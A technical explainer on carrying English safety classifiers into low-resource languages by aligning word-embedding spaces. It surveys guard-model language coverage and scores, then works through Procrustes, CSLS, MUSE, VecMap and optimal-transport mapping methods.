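# Carrying English harm classifiers into low-resource languages by aligning monolingual embedding spaces

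## Safety filters, low-resource languages and word vectors

A safety filter is a classifier that screens what people type into an AI system, or what the system answers, and marks harmful text so that other software can block it. Developers train these filters on texts that a person, or increasingly another AI model, has already labelled as harmful or harmless. Large numbers of labelled texts exist in English, but most other languages have few or none.

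One way round the shortage is to reuse the English filter. Software can turn the words of any language into vectors (lists of numbers) using only ordinary unlabelled text in that language. If a matrix could then map those vectors into the English vector space, placing each word near its English translation, a classifier trained on English harm labels could score the foreign text directly. Computational linguists developed such maps in the 2010s, mainly for translating single words. The question is whether the maps are accurate enough to produce a working safety filter for a language with no labelled examples of harmful text.

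A low-resource language has little digital text or few labelled datasets, but researchers draw the line in different places. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) classifies a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. By that rule Swahili is low-resource and Thai is not. *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025), which presents a safety filter for 100 languages, classifies Swahili as high-resource and Thai as low-resource. A "low-resource average" from one study is therefore a poor guide to the average in another. Filters are probably needed most in low-resource languages, because the AI systems behind them are weaker there too. When Aziz and colleagues tested three chat models across 23 languages, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages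 and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

### Abusive posts and harmful requests

"Harm classifier" can mean a classifier that flags abusive posts, such as hate speech, harassment and threats, or one that flags harmful requests, where someone asks an AI system for help with a crime or an attack. These tasks are quite different, since a request for help poisoning a neighbour's dog can be polite and an insult need not ask for anything.

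OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which documents the company's free moderation service, lists hate and harassment separately from "illicit", a category that covers advice on how to commit illicit acts, such as "how to shoplift". Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists fourteen categories of harm for Llama Guard, from violent crimes to election misinformation, and hate is one of them. A classifier that has learned only hate speech would not cover most of these categories.

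Llama Guard is a guard model, a separate language model that does the filtering. It can check a user's prompt on its own, but to check an answer it needs the prompt as context. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe", plus the codes of any violated categories. With Shieldstral, a guard model from the French company Mistral, the developer writes a yes/no question about the text, and the model returns a number between 0 and 1. Someone must then choose a threshold above which the text counts as harmful. Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B* uses 0.5 in its tests, but no single threshold suits every application. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) notes that the same content can be fine in a cybersecurity research tool and harmful on a mental-health platform.

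Researchers usually grade filters by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision (P) is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall (R) is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. F1 equals 2PR/(P + R) and is often written as a percentage.

### Which languages current filters cover

The filters' official language lists are mostly short. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, and *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists the same languages for text. Microsoft has trained and tested its Content Safety models in eight languages, all European except Japanese and Chinese, and warns that quality in other languages "might vary". Mistral lists twelve languages. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* also lists twelve, although the company's API page for the same model lists only nine. None of these lists includes a language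 below the 0.1% line.

The content filters in Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails service cover many more languages. The list for the higher service tier has 84 entries, counting some languages twice because of different scripts. Amazon has tuned and tested the filters in 17 languages and only tested them in the rest, and it warns that guardrails are ineffective in languages off the list. Apart from Arabic, the only African languages on the list are Afrikaans and Swahili. Hausa, Amharic, Zulu and Yoruba are missing, though Amazon supports the first three for a different feature, which blocks topics that the developer names in advance.

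The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) claims that Alibaba's guard model covers 119 languages and dialects. But about 94% of the training data is in 13 languages, and Chinese and English alone make up almost half. For most of the 119, "supported" seems to mean that the underlying language model was trained on some text in the language, and the developers hope that what it learned about harm in other languages carries over.

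OpenAI's 2026 document gives no scores by language. It reports only better accuracy "across forty languages" than the previous model had, on evaluations from September 2024. The launch post, *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, charts the old and new models' multilingual performance and lists ten languages in which the new model scores higher than the old one did in English. Nearly all ten are widely spoken European or Asian languages. The largest relative gain was 6.4-fold, in Telugu, which requires a very low starting point. If the score cannot exceed 1, the old model must have scored below 0.16.

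Where scores by language do exist, they vary enormously. The Qwen Team ran its own guard and several others on RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity benchmark. These are some of the F1 scores for prompts:

| Guard model | English | Arabic | Average of 30 less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 93.9 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 95.4 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
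| PolyGuard 7B | 91.2 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

WildGuard's developers trained it on English safety data, but it still scores 80.3 in Spanish. In Arabic its score drops sharply. The two Qwen3Guard rows come from the same model, which sorts texts into safe, controversial and unsafe. Strict mode counts the controversial texts as harmful, and loose mode counts them as harmless. Switching from strict to loose lowers the score by 17 points in English and by 40 in the thirty other languages, presumably because the model is less confident in those languages and puts many harmful texts in the middle category. A cut-off that works tolerably in English can therefore work badly in other languages, even when the model has detected the harm.

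African languages are the hardest case. For *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) took questions that experts in six African countries had written to provoke bad answers, used them to generate dialogues and safety rules, and translated both into ten African languages. Qwen3Guard fell from 63.7 in English to 41.8 in the African languages, and Llama Guard 3 fell from 50.2 to 37.6. The best guard in English, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard 20B, fell from 97.3 to 78.3. PolyGuard did not fall, but its English score was already low (58.3, against 60.9 in the African languages). For *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a test in ten African languages with roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts. Nearly half of the guard models scored 53.1 or lower, when random guessing would score about 50.

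Progress has been faster for better-resourced languages. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports an F1 of 87.1 for judging AI answers in English and an average of 83.1 over 17 languages. A method that needed no labels would be most useful for languages outside those 17.

### From words to a harm score

The vectors themselves come cheap. In word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released in 2013, every word starts with a random vector of perhaps 300 numbers. The program then moves through a large body of text one word at a time and looks at each word's neighbours. For a word with vector v and a real neighbour with vector u, it adjusts the numbers so as to increase

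log σ(u · v) + Σⱼ log σ(−uⱼ · v)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and the uⱼ belong to a handful of words picked at random. The first term pulls a word towards the company it keeps, and the sum pushes it away from words that it has no particular connection with. After millions of such steps, words that occur in similar surroundings have similar vectors. Nobody has had to label anything.

Facebook's fastText, from 2016, gives a vector to every short run of letters and adds these up to form a word's vector. This helps a good deal with smaller languages, where the available text may contain one form of a word but not another. In Swahili, for example, *nitakuua* means "I will kill you" and *watakuua* means "they will kill you". If only one of them appears in the text, word2vec has no vector for the other, but fastText can still place it nearby because the two words share most of their letters.

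The simplest way to represent a whole text is to average its word vectors, x = (v₁ + … + vₙ)/n. A linear classifier computes a score s = w · x + b, with weights w and a constant b learned from labelled English texts. The classifier is a flat boundary through the space, with harmful texts on one side and harmless ones on the other. Logistic regression, the usual choice, turns the score into a probability p = σ(s).

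Putting the average into the formula shows what such a classifier can and cannot do:

s = (w · v₁ + … + w · vₙ)/n + b

Each word has a fixed harm score, and a text's score is the mean of its words' scores. Word order has no effect, so "the man shot the police" and "the police shot the man" get the same score. This may not matter much for posts full of slurs, but requests are harder to classify. The Qwen Team trained its guard model on pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake" so that it would not treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. With averaged vectors, those two requests differ by only one word in five, and a harmful request in ordinary words may not stand out at all. Later systems compute a vector for the whole sentence that depends on word order, but a linear classifier can take that vector as input in the same way.

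### The pipeline

For a Swahili prompt and an English classifier, the steps run in this order:

1. Take the target text and split it into words.
2. Look up the target vectors in the Swahili space and average them to get x.
3. Multiply by the map R to get x′ = Rx, a point in the English space.
4. Apply the English classifier unchanged: s = w · x′ + b, and p = σ(s).
5. Compare p with the threshold.
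6. Decide: block the prompt, let it through or send it to a human.

Step 3 is necessary because the coordinates of a word2vec or fastText space are arbitrary. Training depends only on products such as u · v, which stay the same if every vector in the space is rotated in the same way. The random starting values determine which of the many equally good versions of the space training produces. The seventeenth number in a Swahili vector is therefore unrelated to the seventeenth number in an English one, and an English classifier applied directly to Swahili vectors would produce noise. The pattern of distances among words may carry over between languages, and R is an attempt to use that pattern.

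A jointly trained multilingual model needs no mapping R, because its languages share a space from the start. XLM-R, the network behind Bansal and Mishra's filter, learned from text in a hundred languages at once, with one vocabulary and one set of weights. When a harm classifier transfers from English to Hausa inside such a model, the result is useful for Hausa, but it is weak evidence about whether two spaces trained separately can be aligned afterwards.

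### Four meanings of "without labelled data"

Papers on this subject often describe their methods as working "without labelled data", a phrase that covers at least four situations. In each one, the developer has fewer resources than in the one before.

1. There are no harm labels in the target language to train on.
2. There is also no labelled development set, the small sample on which a developer tunes settings such as the threshold.
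3. There is also no dictionary or parallel text (sentences paired with their translations) from which to compute the map.
4. There is also no labelled test set.

Losing the development set matters because the threshold depends on it. Aziz and colleagues found that thresholds carried over from high-resource languages can fit badly, and that one or two labelled examples of each class in the new language often helped. Without a dictionary, R has to be estimated from the shapes of the two embedding spaces alone. Lacking a dictionary is probably the least common situation in practice, since many languages have a dictionary or a translated Bible but no harm labels.

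A company launching a product in a low-resource language may well have no test set, and so no way to know whether its filter works. Amazon and Microsoft both tell customers to test filters in their own languages, which requires labelled texts. The usual substitute is a machine-translated English test set. Bansal and Mishra used this method for eleven low-resource languages, and their larger model scored between 82.6 and 86.3, against 86.3 in English. They caution that such scores are only as good as the translations. The same model scored 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a naturally collected test set with harm labels that reflect local norms.

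## Computing the map from a small bilingual dictionary

The easiest way to find the map is to take a list of words with known translations and fit a matrix that moves each foreign word's vector close to the vector of its English translation. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever did this first, in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (2013), after noticing that the vectors for the numbers one to five form much the same pattern in English and Spanish, apart from a rotation. They built their seed dictionary by translating the 5,000 most frequent words of one language with Google Translate.

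From here on, x is the vector of an English word and y the vector of its translation, so the map takes y to a point near x. Mikolov and colleagues allowed any matrix W at all and chose the one that minimises

Σᵢ ‖W yᵢ − xᵢ‖²

They approached the minimum in many small steps, but ordinary least squares gives it directly as W = (Σ xᵢyᵢᵀ)(Σ yᵢyᵢᵀ)⁻¹. They then tested their maps on 1,000 further words, mapping each word and taking its nearest neighbour in the other language as the translation. The nearest neighbour was the one with the highest cosine similarity (the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths). Precision at 1 was 33% from English to Spanish and 27% from English to Czech. Word vectors trained on several billion words of news raised the Spanish figure to 53%. These figures are somewhat too low because the test counted synonyms as mistakes.

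W can easily overfit a small dictionary. A 300 × 300 matrix has 90,000 adjustable numbers, and each seed pair supplies only 300 equations. With 300 pairs or fewer, W can usually fit every pair exactly, including the wrong ones, by stretching some directions and shrinking others. This also distorts the vectors of words outside the dictionary, which are nearly all the words in the language.

### Orthogonal Procrustes

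In *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015) therefore required the matrix to be orthogonal (RᵀR = I). An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect a space but cannot change its shape. Finding the best such matrix is called the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Peter Schönemann solved it in 1966, but Xing's group only approximated the solution. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2016) applied the exact solution to word vectors in *Learning principled bilingual mappings of word embeddings while preserving monolingual invariance*. Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017) did so independently in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*.

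The quantity to minimise is the same as before, with R in place of W. Each term expands to

‖R yᵢ − xᵢ‖² = ‖R yᵢ‖² + ‖xᵢ‖² − 2 xᵢᵀR yᵢ

Since R leaves lengths alone, ‖R yᵢ‖ equals ‖yᵢ‖, and the first two terms are fixed. Only the last one depends on R, so the best R is the one that makes Σ xᵢᵀR yᵢ as large as possible. It can be found in four steps:

1. Add up the pairs in a single matrix, M = Σ xᵢyᵢᵀ. The sum to maximise is then tr(R Mᵀ), where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.
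2. Take the singular value decomposition M = U S Vᵀ. Here U and V are orthogonal, and S is diagonal with entries s₁, s₂, …, none of them negative.
3. Substitute this into the trace. Matrices inside a trace can rotate places, so tr(R V S Uᵀ) = tr(S UᵀR V) = Σₖ sₖzₖₖ, where Z = UᵀR V.
4. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too, and none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when Z = I, which gives R = U Vᵀ.

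M is a 300 × 300 matrix regardless of the dictionary's length, so an ordinary laptop can do the calculation in well under a second. The dictionary needs at least 300 pairs, because with fewer, some of M's singular values are zero, and in those directions any choice of R fits the pairs equally well. The software still returns a matrix, but part of it is arbitrary.

### An example in two dimensions

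Suppose that two English words have the vectors x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1), and that their translations have the vectors y₁ = (0, 1) and y₂ = (−1, 0). Then

M = x₁y₁ᵀ + x₂y₂ᵀ = [0 1; −1 0]

with a semicolon between the rows. This M is already orthogonal, so both singular values are 1 and R = M. It is a clockwise quarter turn, which takes y₁ to (1, 0) and y₂ to (0, 1). Both pairs fit perfectly.

Now add a third pair, x₃ = (0, −1) and y₃ = (0, −1). The quarter turn sends y₃ to (−1, 0), at a squared distance of 2 from where it should be. No other rotation or reflection can fit all three pairs either, because y₁ and y₃ point in opposite directions while x₁ and x₃ are at right angles. The new matrix is M = [0 1; −1 1], with singular values of about 1.618 and 0.618, and the solution becomes

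R = (1/√5) [1 2; −2 1]

This is a clockwise turn of about 63 degrees instead of 90. The squared distance is 0.21 for each of the first two pairs and 1.11 for the third, a total of 1.53. The fit reduces the error on the bad pair by adding a little error to the two good ones.

Least squares does better on the same three pairs, with a total error of exactly 1. Its matrix, W = [0 0.5; −1 0.5], fits y₂ perfectly and misses each of the others by 0.5. But W distorts the space. y₁ and y₂ were at right angles, as were their English counterparts, and W puts them 45 degrees apart and shortens y₁ by about 30%. A fourth word between y₁ and y₂ would be distorted in the same way, although nothing was wrong with either of their dictionary pairs.

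### How much the restriction helps

An orthogonal map R preserves the distance between any two target-language vectors a and b, since ‖Ra − Rb‖ = ‖a − b‖. If threats form a tight cluster in the Swahili space, they will form an equally tight cluster in the English space, though it may be in the wrong place. Doval, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2019) give this as one reason for using orthogonal maps. Their other reason is that orthogonal maps can be learned more reliably from small or noisy dictionaries.

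Smith and colleagues tested the second point with a deliberately poor dictionary. They paired each English word with the identically spelled Italian word, where one existed, which gave 47,074 pairs. Many were correct ("London", "DNA"), but nobody had checked them. With this dictionary, least squares translated 1% of the English test words correctly and the orthogonal method translated 40%. With a proper dictionary of 5,000 pairs, the scores were 34% and 43%. The comparison favors the orthogonal method because it also used a better lookup rule and dropped the least useful dimensions. Those extras account for about six of the nine points between the methods with the proper dictionary, but they can hardly account for the 39-point gap with the poor one.

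Smith and colleagues also argue that the map must, in principle, be orthogonal. If R maps Italian into English and Rᵀ maps English back, a round trip should return each word to its starting point, so RᵀR = I. This argument assumes that the best return map is the transpose of the outward one. When two languages match only roughly, that may not hold, and the best outward map may have to stretch the space.

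A comparison by Joulin, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Loss in Translation*, suggests that the benefit is modest for well-matched languages and can be very large elsewhere. They gave each method 5,000 English words with translations, vectors trained on Wikipedia and the same lookup rule. The figures are precision at 1 when translating into English, the direction that a harm classifier needs. The last row averages these five directions and the five reverse ones:

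| From | Least squares | Orthogonal Procrustes | RCSLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 80.7 | 82.9 | 86.3 |
| French | 80.7 | 82.4 | 84.1 |
| German | 70.1 | 72.4 | 76.3 |
| Russian | 60.2 | 63.7 | 67.2 |
| Chinese | 4.0 | 36.7 | 46.4 |
| All ten directions | 61.5 | 66.8 | 71.0 |

Procrustes outperforms least squares by 5.3 points on average, but more than half of that difference comes from the Chinese-to-English mapping. Without that pair, the average difference is about 2.3 points. The method in the last column doesn't require the map to be orthogonal, yet it performs best.

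### Length and centring

Before fitting R, researchers usually divide each vector by its length so that pairs with long vectors don't dominate M. They also subtract the language's average vector from every word's vector, which centres the space on zero. Unit length also makes the training, mapping and lookup steps consistent. Word2vec trains on dot products, fitting R minimises distances, and the lookup uses cosines. For vectors of length 1, the dot product equals the cosine, and ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so minimising the distance maximises both.

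*Are Girls Neko or Shōjo?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives a more basic reason. If R is orthogonal and R y = x, then x and y must have the same length. If R takes every foreign word to its translation, it must also take the foreign average to the English average, so the two averages must have the same length too. Raw word vectors satisfy neither condition. Setting all the lengths to 1 and both averages to zero satisfies both. However, centring changes the lengths and fixing the lengths moves the average, so doing each once leaves at least one condition slightly unmet. Zhang and colleagues therefore alternate the two steps, usually for five rounds, and call this iterative normalisation.

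For an orthogonal map from English to Japanese, precision at 1 was 1.7% with raw vectors, 12.3% after one round of centring and rescaling, and 44.3% after iterative normalisation. For Hindi it rose only from 33.3% to 36.7%, and for Spanish it barely changed from 81.4%. Normalising the vectors takes almost no computation and can greatly improve a map that almost always fails, but it seldom makes much difference to one that already works moderately well.

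The English vectors used to train the classifier and the vectors mapped into English must be prepared in the same way. If R is fitted to centred vectors but the harm classifier was trained on uncentred ones, every mapped text will be displaced by the same amount, and some will land on the wrong side of the boundary. The correct input is then x̄ + R(y − ȳ), where x̄ is the average English vector and ȳ is the average vector in the other language. Length is harder to restore, because dividing a vector by its length discards that information. The simplest solution is to train the English classifier on vectors that have gone through the same steps, though this may reduce accuracy. *Neural Cross-Lingual Named Entity Recognition with Minimal Resources* (2018), which studies software that finds names in text, reports better results when the recogniser is trained on vectors with their original lengths,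 even though the map was computed from unit-length vectors.

### Looser maps

Several methods relax the restriction to rotations and reflections. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) transforms both languages' spaces to find directions in which translated words vary together. Smith and colleagues showed that CCA is equivalent to "whitening" each space and then applying an ordinary Procrustes rotation. Whitening rescales a space so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated, so CCA does not preserve the original distances within each language. Smith and colleagues found that CCA translated English into Italian about as well as the plain rotation, at 36% against 37%.

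Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018) found in *Generalizing and Improving Bilingual Word Embedding Mappings with a Multi-Step Framework* that whitening the vectors and leaving them white lowered accuracy by seven to nine points in each of four language pairs, including English-Italian. Their software, VecMap, whitens and rotates both languages' vectors, weights each direction by how strongly the two languages agree along it, and then undoes the whitening. Undoing the whitening properly made little difference on its own, but weighting the language being looked up added three to five points.

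Weighting the other language instead made accuracy slightly worse. Artetxe and colleagues note that the choice of language would not matter if the lookup used dot products, and they attribute the difference to how cosine similarity rescales each word's vector. Part of the gain therefore comes from the lookup and might not carry over to a classifier.

Least squares is a poorly chosen version of the same procedure. It whitens both languages and weights the one being mapped, then gives both spaces the variances of the other language. In the tests by Artetxe and colleagues, giving both spaces one language's variances lowered scores by two to four points in most cases compared with not whitening at all.

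Procrustes only brings each word close to its translation. The RCSLS method of Joulin and colleagues also pushes each mapped word away from its ten nearest neighbours in the other language, so that the right translation stands out. If the translation is one of those neighbours, the pull towards it is stronger than the push. RCSLS works with orthogonal matrices, but Joulin and colleagues gained another 0.8 points by dropping that restriction. Some of the large gain for Chinese may come from centring, which they applied only to that language.

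Unlike W in the example, the unrestricted map apparently did not damage the vectors. Joulin and colleagues tested vectors in seven languages on word analogies (Paris is to France as Rome is to what?), and average accuracy rose from 57.3% before mapping to 58.5% after. But RCSLS needs carefully prepared vectors. Zhang and colleagues got 50.5% accuracy translating from English to Spanish with raw vectors, far below the plain rotation, and 83.9% after iterative normalisation.

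### Hubs

Nearly all of these scores come from looking up translations, and vectors called hubs cause errors in that lookup. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, a hub is the nearest neighbour of a great many other vectors, while some vectors are the nearest neighbour of none. If an English word is a hub, the lookup will wrongly return it as the translation of dozens of unrelated foreign words.

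The usual remedy is cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), from Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*. It makes words in crowded neighbourhoods count as less similar:

CSLS(Ry, x) = 2 cos(Ry, x) − r(Ry) − r(x)

Here r(Ry) is the average cosine between the mapped word and its ten nearest English neighbours, and r(x) is the average cosine between the English word and its ten nearest mapped foreign words. For a given foreign word, r(Ry) is the same for every English candidate, so only r(x) can change the ranking from that of plain cosine. Suppose a hub has a cosine of 0.60 with the mapped word and an r of 0.55, while the correct translation has a cosine of 0.56 and an r of 0.40. Plain cosine picks the hub. CSLS picks the correct translation, since without the shared r(Ry) term the scores are 1.20 − 0.55 = 0.65 for the hub and 1.12 − 0.40 =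 0.72 for the correct translation.

With the same orthogonal map, the new rule raised precision at 1 from 77.4% to 81.4% for English to Spanish, and from 22.1% to 29.3% for English to Esperanto. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), a study of African languages, and *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (2026) both still use the rule with ten neighbours.

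A harm classifier does not look up the nearest English word, so hubs cannot distort its scores in this way and CSLS cannot improve them, unless a method uses lookup to enlarge the seed dictionary before fitting R again. The seven-point gain in Esperanto would not change any harm score, because R is the same with or without CSLS.

This makes it awkward to choose a map by its precision at 1. Glavaš, Litschko and colleagues complain in *How to (Properly) Evaluate Cross-Lingual Word Embeddings* that researchers have judged mapping methods almost exclusively by word translation. De Vries and Nissim (2020) cite that study in *As Good as New* as evidence that Procrustes does better than RCSLS in tasks such as natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), although RCSLS translates words better.

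Their own experiment is a more extreme example. They had given the small version of the language model GPT-2 new Italian and Dutch vocabularies, and wanted to move these word vectors into the space of a larger version. Their seed dictionary was the 50,000 English tokens (words and word fragments) that both versions share. Procrustes preserved neighbourhoods better than least squares, keeping on average 61% of a vector's 1,000 nearest English neighbours, against 56%. But when the larger model used the Italian vectors to predict text, its perplexity was 364 with least squares and about eight trillion with Procrustes. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing among, so blind guessing would give a figure in the tens of thousands. GPT-2 presumably needs vectors of about the right length, and a rotation cannot change their length. A linear classifier's score also depends on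 vector length, though the classifier is much less sensitive to it.

### Where the seed pairs come from

Mikolov and colleagues got their dictionary from Google Translate, which is convenient, but with a translation system one could simply translate the text instead. For languages without a usable translation system, the largest source is probably PanLex, a database that pools existing dictionaries. According to *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues, 2019), it covers around 1,300 language varieties and over 12 million expressions. That averages about 9,000 expressions per variety, but the large languages surely have far more. Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary, also lists translations under many of its English entries, but its coverage is very uneven.

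Where no direct dictionary exists, triangulation can produce one by joining two dictionaries that share a language. Anastasopoulos and Neubig (2019), in *Should All Cross-Lingual Embeddings Speak English?*, used it to extend a standard collection of English-centred dictionaries to all pairs of its languages, and made new dictionaries for under-represented languages. Ambiguous words can introduce errors. If the shared language is English, for example, "bank" would link a word for a riverside to a word for a lender. Anastasopoulos and Neubig also found that English is not always the best language to map the others into, but a developer whose harm labels are in English has little choice.

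Translated sentences can replace a dictionary. Smith and colleagues represented each sentence of the European Parliament's proceedings by the sum of its word vectors, scaled to length 1, and fitted R to 500,000 English–Italian sentence pairs. This map translated single words as well as one fitted to 5,000 dictionary entries. A map fitted to sentences also picked the correct Italian translation of an English sentence from 200,000 candidates 68% of the time, against 55% for a map fitted to a dictionary. This is encouraging for a classifier that works on averaged vectors, because it also handles whole texts. But a translated Bible would supply only about 31,000 verses, and few of them resemble a modern request for help with a crime.

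Vulić and colleagues tested dictionaries of 5,000, 1,000 and 500 word pairs from PanLex on every combination of 15 languages, including Basque, Georgian and Estonian. Even 500 pairs were enough to produce a working map in all 210 cases, provided that the software then enlarged the dictionary automatically. A bilingual speaker could write out 500 pairs in a day or two. But all 15 languages had good word vectors, trained on Wikipedia and Common Crawl, and none was African.

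The map is much less accurate for languages with little text, even with a long dictionary. In *IsoVec*, Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) trained vectors on 8 to 15 million words each of Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil, and mapped them into the English space with VecMap, using more than 6,000 seed pairs per language. Precision at 1 was 15.2% for Bengali, 14.4% for Ukrainian and 11.6% for Tamil.

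A shortage of text reduces translation accuracy most for rare words. When Mikolov and colleagues translated less frequent English words into Spanish, the correct answer was among the top five about 60% of the time with vectors trained on billions of words, and 25% of the time with vectors trained on their smaller collections. Even with plenty of text, Smith and colleagues correctly translated 69% of test words from the 5,000 most common and 20% of those ranked between 100,000 and 200,000. Many slurs and the names of most drugs and weapons are fairly rare words. A developer can add some of them to the seed dictionary by hand, but R is a single map for the whole vocabulary, and a few dozen extra pairs among thousands will hardly change it.

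## Finding the map without any translation pairs

A map and a dictionary each produce the other. With enough word pairs, the Procrustes formula gives R. With R, a program can pair each foreign word with its nearest English neighbour. A developer who has neither can guess one of them and then alternate, a procedure called self-learning:

1. Fit R to the current word pairs.
2. Map every foreign word with R and pair it with the nearest English word.
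3. Go back to step 1 with the new pairs, and stop when the pairs no longer get closer.

Let Dᵢⱼ be 1 if foreign word i is currently paired with English word j, and 0 otherwise. Neither of the first two steps can lower the total similarity Σ Dᵢⱼ (R yᵢ · xⱼ), so the loop always converges. But it may converge to a local optimum, a solution that neither step can improve, and most of these are useless. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, started the loop without a sensible first guess, ten times for each of four language pairs. All forty runs failed, with a best accuracy of 0.13%.

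### MUSE: making two clouds overlap

Conneau and colleagues get their first guess from adversarial training, in software called MUSE. A neural network called the discriminator receives one vector at a time and outputs P, the probability that the vector is a mapped foreign word and not an English one. Training alternates between two updates. One adjusts the discriminator to lower

−mean log P(Ry) − mean log(1 − P(x))

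and the other adjusts R to lower the same expression with the labels swapped. Only one term of that expression depends on R, −mean log(1 − P(Ry)), so R changes until the mapped foreign vectors pass for English ones. After each update, a small correction, R ← 1.01R − 0.01(RRᵀ)R, pulls R back towards an orthogonal matrix.

The discriminator has no information about which word a vector belongs to, so the two clouds of vectors can overlap quite well even when many words have the wrong neighbours. MUSE therefore refines the map by taking the most frequent words, keeping only the pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours under CSLS, and fitting R to those pairs with Procrustes. It uses frequent words because rare words' vectors have been updated less often in training, which makes them poor anchors.

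Without translation pairs, nobody can measure accuracy during training either. Conneau and colleagues instead track the average cosine between 10,000 frequent words and their supposed translations, and keep the map that scores highest. These are their precision-at-1 figures for translation into English:

| From | Adversarial start | After refinement | Procrustes with a 5,000-word dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
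| Spanish | 79.7 | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| German | 66.4 | 72.2 | 72.4 |
| Russian | 48.1 | 59.1 | 63.7 |
| Chinese | 28.3 | 31.4 | 36.7 |
| Esperanto | 16.6 | 25.6 | 25.3 |

*A survey of neural-network-based methods utilising comparable data for finding translation equivalents* (2024) points out that the test dictionaries contain wrong translations because software compiled them. Still, matching the results of a 5,000-word dictionary in three of five languages was remarkable. Esperanto, which Conneau and colleagues present as their low-resource case, is fairly easy because its vocabulary comes mostly from European languages.

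All these vectors came from Wikipedia, whose editions cover many of the same subjects. When Artetxe and colleagues ran MUSE on vectors from web crawls and news, it exceeded 5% accuracy in nine of ten runs for German, six for Spanish, three for Italian and none for Finnish.

### VecMap: comparing lists of similarities

The unsupervised version of VecMap starts from the similarities among words of the same language, which a rotation cannot change. Suppose "two" has a similarity of 0.8 to "three", 0.7 to "four" and 0.1 to "cat". The Italian word *due* should have about the same similarities to *tre*, *quattro* and *gatto*, but without translations the program can't match these entries one by one. It therefore sorts each word's similarities from highest to lowest. "Two" and *due* now both have the list (0.8, 0.7, 0.1), while "cat" has a much flatter one. The program pairs the words whose lists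 are most alike. In practice, each list covers the 4,000 most frequent words.

Sorting discards a lot of information, and only 0.52% of the entries in the first English–Italian dictionary were correct. The map built from this dictionary gave true translations an average cosine of 0.112, compared with 0.009 for a random map and 0.582 for the best supervised one.

Ordinary self-learning could not recover from such a weak start, so Artetxe and colleagues changed how the loop picks new pairs:

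- It sets 90% of the similarities to zero at random, so that the pairs vary from round to round and the loop can escape a bad solution. The share that it keeps doubles whenever progress stalls.
- It uses only the 20,000 most frequent words of each language.
- It looks words up with CSLS.
- It pairs words in both directions and combines the two lists.

The random zeroing mattered only for Finnish, but without CSLS, English–Italian accuracy fell from 48% to zero. Here the lookup rule does affect R and therefore any harm score computed with it.

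The full system succeeded in all forty runs. Its average accuracy from English was 48.1% for Italian, 48.2% for German, 37.3% for Spanish and 32.6% for Finnish, compared with 45.3%, 44.1%, 36.6% and 32.9% for the best of the earlier methods that used 5,000 dictionary pairs. Vulić and colleagues object that this comparison was unfair, because most of the supervised methods had no self-learning loop. When they gave a supervised version the same loop and normalisation, it beat the unsupervised version in all 210 of their language pairs, even with only 500 seed pairs.

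### Optimal transport

Self-learning commits to one translation per word in each round. Optimal transport uses a softer dictionary, a table Γ in which Γᵢⱼ is the weight of the match between English word i and foreign word j. Every word has the same total weight to distribute. One version, known as Wasserstein-Procrustes, looks for the Γ and R that together minimise

Σ Γᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − R yⱼ‖²

by improving each in turn. This is the same circular problem with soft pairs, and it is just as sensitive to the starting point.

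Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, remove R from the problem. They compute the similarity Cᵢₖ between every two English words and C′ⱼₗ between every two foreign words, and minimise

Σ (Cᵢₖ − C′ⱼₗ)² Γᵢⱼ Γₖₗ

over all i, j, k and l. If Γ matches "two" with *due* and "cat" with *gatto*, the cost is the squared difference between the two–cat similarity and the *due*–*gatto* similarity. VecMap's sorted lists use the same similarities but lose track of which word each one belongs to, whereas this method keeps that information.

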